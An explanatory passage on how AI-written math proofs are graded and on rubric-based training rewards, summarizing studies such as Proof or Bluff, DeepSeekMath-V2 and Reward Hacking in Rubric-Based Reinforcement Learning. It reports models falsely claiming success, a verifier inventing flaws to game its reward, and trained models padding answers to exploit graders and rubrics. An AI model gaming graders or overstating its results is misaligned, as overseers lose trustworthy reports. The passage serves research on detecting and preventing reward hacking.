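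Programs can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, but a proof in ordinary prose needs a reader. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) recruited four judges who had competed for their countries at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stage of national selection. Eleven models attempted each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times. Two judges graded each solution out of 7, using a marking scheme that gave partial credit.

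The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the models averaged 2 or less. At the time, similar models did about as well as top human competitors in contests that check only a final number. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models' output almost always included a claim of success.

Some of the models' mistakes seemed to come from training on final answers. Models often generalized from a pattern in a few small cases, which can earn full marks when only the final answer is graded. They also put final answers in boxes without being asked. One model correctly found that all even numbers satisfied a condition, then boxed only the number 2.

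### DeepSeek's proof checker

Models improved quickly after that. In November 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) described a DeepSeek model trained to write proofs, with a learned judge providing the reward. For R1, the company had avoided learned judges on reasoning tasks because models tend to game them. But proofs often have no final answer to compare, so it had little choice.

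Mathematical experts first scored sample proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound overall with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. A model called the verifier then learned to list a proof's problems and predict the experts' score, with the reward

verifier reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − experts' score|)

where format is 1 if the report has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The verifier could game this reward. If a proof deserved 0, it got full marks for predicting 0, even if it had invented the flaw it reported.

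To prevent this, experts also graded the verifier's reports, and DeepSeek trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, on those grades. The verifier's reward was now multiplied by the meta-verifier's score, so a made-up flaw lowered the reward even when the verifier's predicted score was right. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its predicted scores were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier produced those quality ratings, and the verifier had been trained to raise them.

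The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work:

reward = format × [0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of self-assessment]

The self-assessment is scored on whether it predicts the verifier's score and gives sound reasons. A correct proof with a correct self-assessment receives a reward of 1. A fatally flawed proof receives 0.24 if the self-assessment properly explains the flaw and 0 if it rates the proof correct. Before this training, the model tended to rate its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes.

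As the proofs got better, their errors became harder to find, so DeepSeek kept retraining the verifier. In the last two rounds, DeepSeek replaced human labels with labels generated by running the verifier and meta-verifier many times. The company reports that these labels agreed well with expert judgment when checked.

The finished model used a lot of computing to write, check and revise proofs, starting with 64 per problem. Experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. They gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. DeepSeek ran these evaluations itself, but the experts read the proofs instead of relying on the verifier's scores. Training against a learned judge therefore produced real proofs, at least when that judge had learned from experts' marks for validity and DeepSeek kept improving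 it.

### How well models grade proofs in 2026

Other graders still fall short of experts at giving partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, producing 48 solutions that deserved various grades. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and larger differences in grade lower the score more.

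Two human experts agreed at 0.76. All the models stayed below 0.70, even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without these, the best model reached only 0.53. In single attempts with the solution and marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B graded proofs an average of 1.4 to 2.2 points out of 7 too high, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded them 0.7 points too low. The test was small, with 48 solutions to six problems, and these are not the strongest models of autumn 2026.

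Making a model argue for every possible grade before choosing one raised agreement to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. Taking a majority vote of ordinary attempts reached at most 0.46 and 0.41, respectively. But arguing for every grade requires a reference solution, which nobody has for an unsolved problem.

A cheaper judge seems to be enough for deciding only whether a proof passes. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap, openly available models did as well as leading ones on pass/fail grading, at 1 to 10% of the cost. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) tested a stricter grading procedure on prose proofs in research-level mathematics. The procedure accepted fewer bad proofs but rejected more good ones, so overall agreement with human graders did not improve.

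Experts also have to decide how strict to be. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes paid graders who spent two days at Harvard reading proofs by AI models. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, as mathematics journals often do, but some proofs were borderline.

### Whether a step is valid and whether it reads well

A mathematician can judge a proof by whether each step follows from the previous ones or by how pleasant it is to read. Someone judging validity should reject an elegant proof if changing one plus sign to a minus has made it invalid, and accept a valid proof even if its prose is clumsy. But a rater who simply picks the better of two proofs combines both judgments in one choice.

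Petrov and colleagues also tried language models as graders, and the graders' mistakes suggest that readability influenced them. One grader, o3-mini, gave its highest score, 23.8 out of 42, to a model called QwQ, which the human judges had given 1.2. The researchers think this was because QwQ's attempts were simple and easy to interpret. o3-mini also gave two models that often presented their work chaotically lower scores than others that the human judges had rated about the same.

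In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues later studied readability separately. They had found that models often write elegant-looking but wrong proofs when they can't solve a problem, so they compared two proofs only if both were correct. Most of their measures have no best value, since an expert may want the shortest possible argument while a novice needs the steps that the expert would skip. Most of the five measures were only weakly correlated with accuracy, although the most accurate models also led on four of them. Language models made most of these judgments too, so the study doesn't show which proofs mathematicians enjoy.

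The two judgments overlap when a proof leaves something out. Whether an omission is a gap depends partly on what readers can fill in. In the 2025 olympiad test, for example, o3-mini often labeled essential steps "trivial". Experts can disagree about such cases, and in *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory, two experts agreed only moderately. But experts can usually settle an argument about a gap by trying to fill it, while an expert and a novice who want different amounts of detail have no similar question to settle.

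A person who checks whether each step of a proof is valid is rewarding the proof's result, even though the reward comes from human judgment and concerns the reasoning. The same person could reward style if the developers asked only for a preference between proofs.

### From marks to rubrics

Developers can make this separation explicit by giving the grader a rubric with separate criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion a weight and calculate

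reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

In their scheme, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Avoiding a specific pitfall has a weight of 0.9. A rubric for the bus problem could look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 4 as the number of buses | 1.0 | No | Yes |
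| Avoids leaving anyone without a seat | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Explains why three buses are too few | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Sets out the work in numbered steps | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.3 / 2.9 = 0.10 | 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90 |

The rubric still rewards numbered steps, so a model that gives the right answer can get a higher reward by adding them. But steps alone can't make up for a wrong answer. A developer has to write these weights down, so anyone who can see the rubric can dispute them. A reward model instead infers its weights from raters' choices. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an ordinary answer check is a rubric with a single criterion.

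### Right answers with unsupported steps

A rubric can also penalize bad reasoning behind a right answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined a small model trained on final answers and found six kinds of unsound reasoning that led it to right answers. In one, the model simplified 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In another, which they call a miracle step, it got lost in its derivation and then suddenly wrote the correct result.

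They suspect the model sometimes repeats an answer from its training text. When they made it answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed reasoning. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem, with criteria such as checking that an operation is allowed and connecting each step to the next. They trained a smaller model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics. They then trained one language model on those scores and another on final answers alone.

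| Flaw behind a right answer | Trained on final answers | Trained on rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Operation used without checking its conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Harmless errors became more common because the model wrote longer derivations, which gave it more chances to slip.

Each model also made 1,024 attempts at every problem from the 2024 AIME competition. The model trained on final answers produced at least one right answer for about 58% of the problems, but at least one right answer with sound reasoning for only 26.7%. The rubric-trained model reached about 84% and 62.6% on the same measures, so rewarding the reasoning improved the answers too.

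Gemini both wrote the rubrics and judged whether the finished models' reasoning was sound, so it could have favored solutions that suited its own criteria. Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement and no bias toward the rubric-trained model. But they did not test Gemini scoring solutions without rubrics, so some of the improvement may come from using a strong judge.

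### Open-ended answers

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics for medical questions, where a good answer can't be checked against a single number. They trained a small model with several rewards and tested it on part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
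| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric, and a rubric based on a reference answer helped most. The judge's knowledge of the right answer seems to matter at least as much as the checklist format. In the best method, the judge read the rubric and then gave one overall rating, which worked better than the fixed weighted sum in the formula above.

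HealthBench also uses rubrics, so a model that has learned to satisfy checklists has an advantage there. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions also improved, by up to 7% over training on a judge's overall rating. This is better evidence that the gains weren't limited to tests graded with checklists.

### How models game rubrics

A model can exploit the grader's mistakes or the rubric's omissions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on medical and science questions with a weak or a strong grader, then had three leading models check the grades.

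With the weak grader, GPT-4o mini, a growing share of the medical model's new credit was undeserved. The three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit early in training, and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made similar mistakes. They accepted half of a two-part requirement, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a statement on the right topic that didn't make the required point.

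A better grader did not solve the other problem. In the medical run with the strong grader, the three judges preferred the trained model's answer to the original's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they did not. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A few more criteria would give the bus rubric the same weakness. Suppose it also gives 0.7 each for stating the numbers of pupils and teachers, for dividing by 48 and for giving the quotient, plus 0.3 for a friendly opening. Response A meets all four criteria and Response B meets none, so A now scores 2.7 out of 5.3 and B scores 2.6. Response A gets the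 higher score with the wrong answer, even though every criterion looks reasonable and the grader has made no mistake.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that this imbalance caused the decline in quality. They ran each training setup only once, and all their judges were language models. Still, the overall comparisons picked up inaccuracy and padding that the rubric mostly hadn't penalized. Overall preferences can reflect faults that nobody thought to list, and a developer who uses only a rubric loses this advantage.

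*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria during training, so that a model can't keep optimizing for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training. Developers could also put more weight on avoiding false claims. But a grader would have to check every sentence to confirm that an answer contains no false claims, whereas they can see at a glance whether it mentions a side effect.
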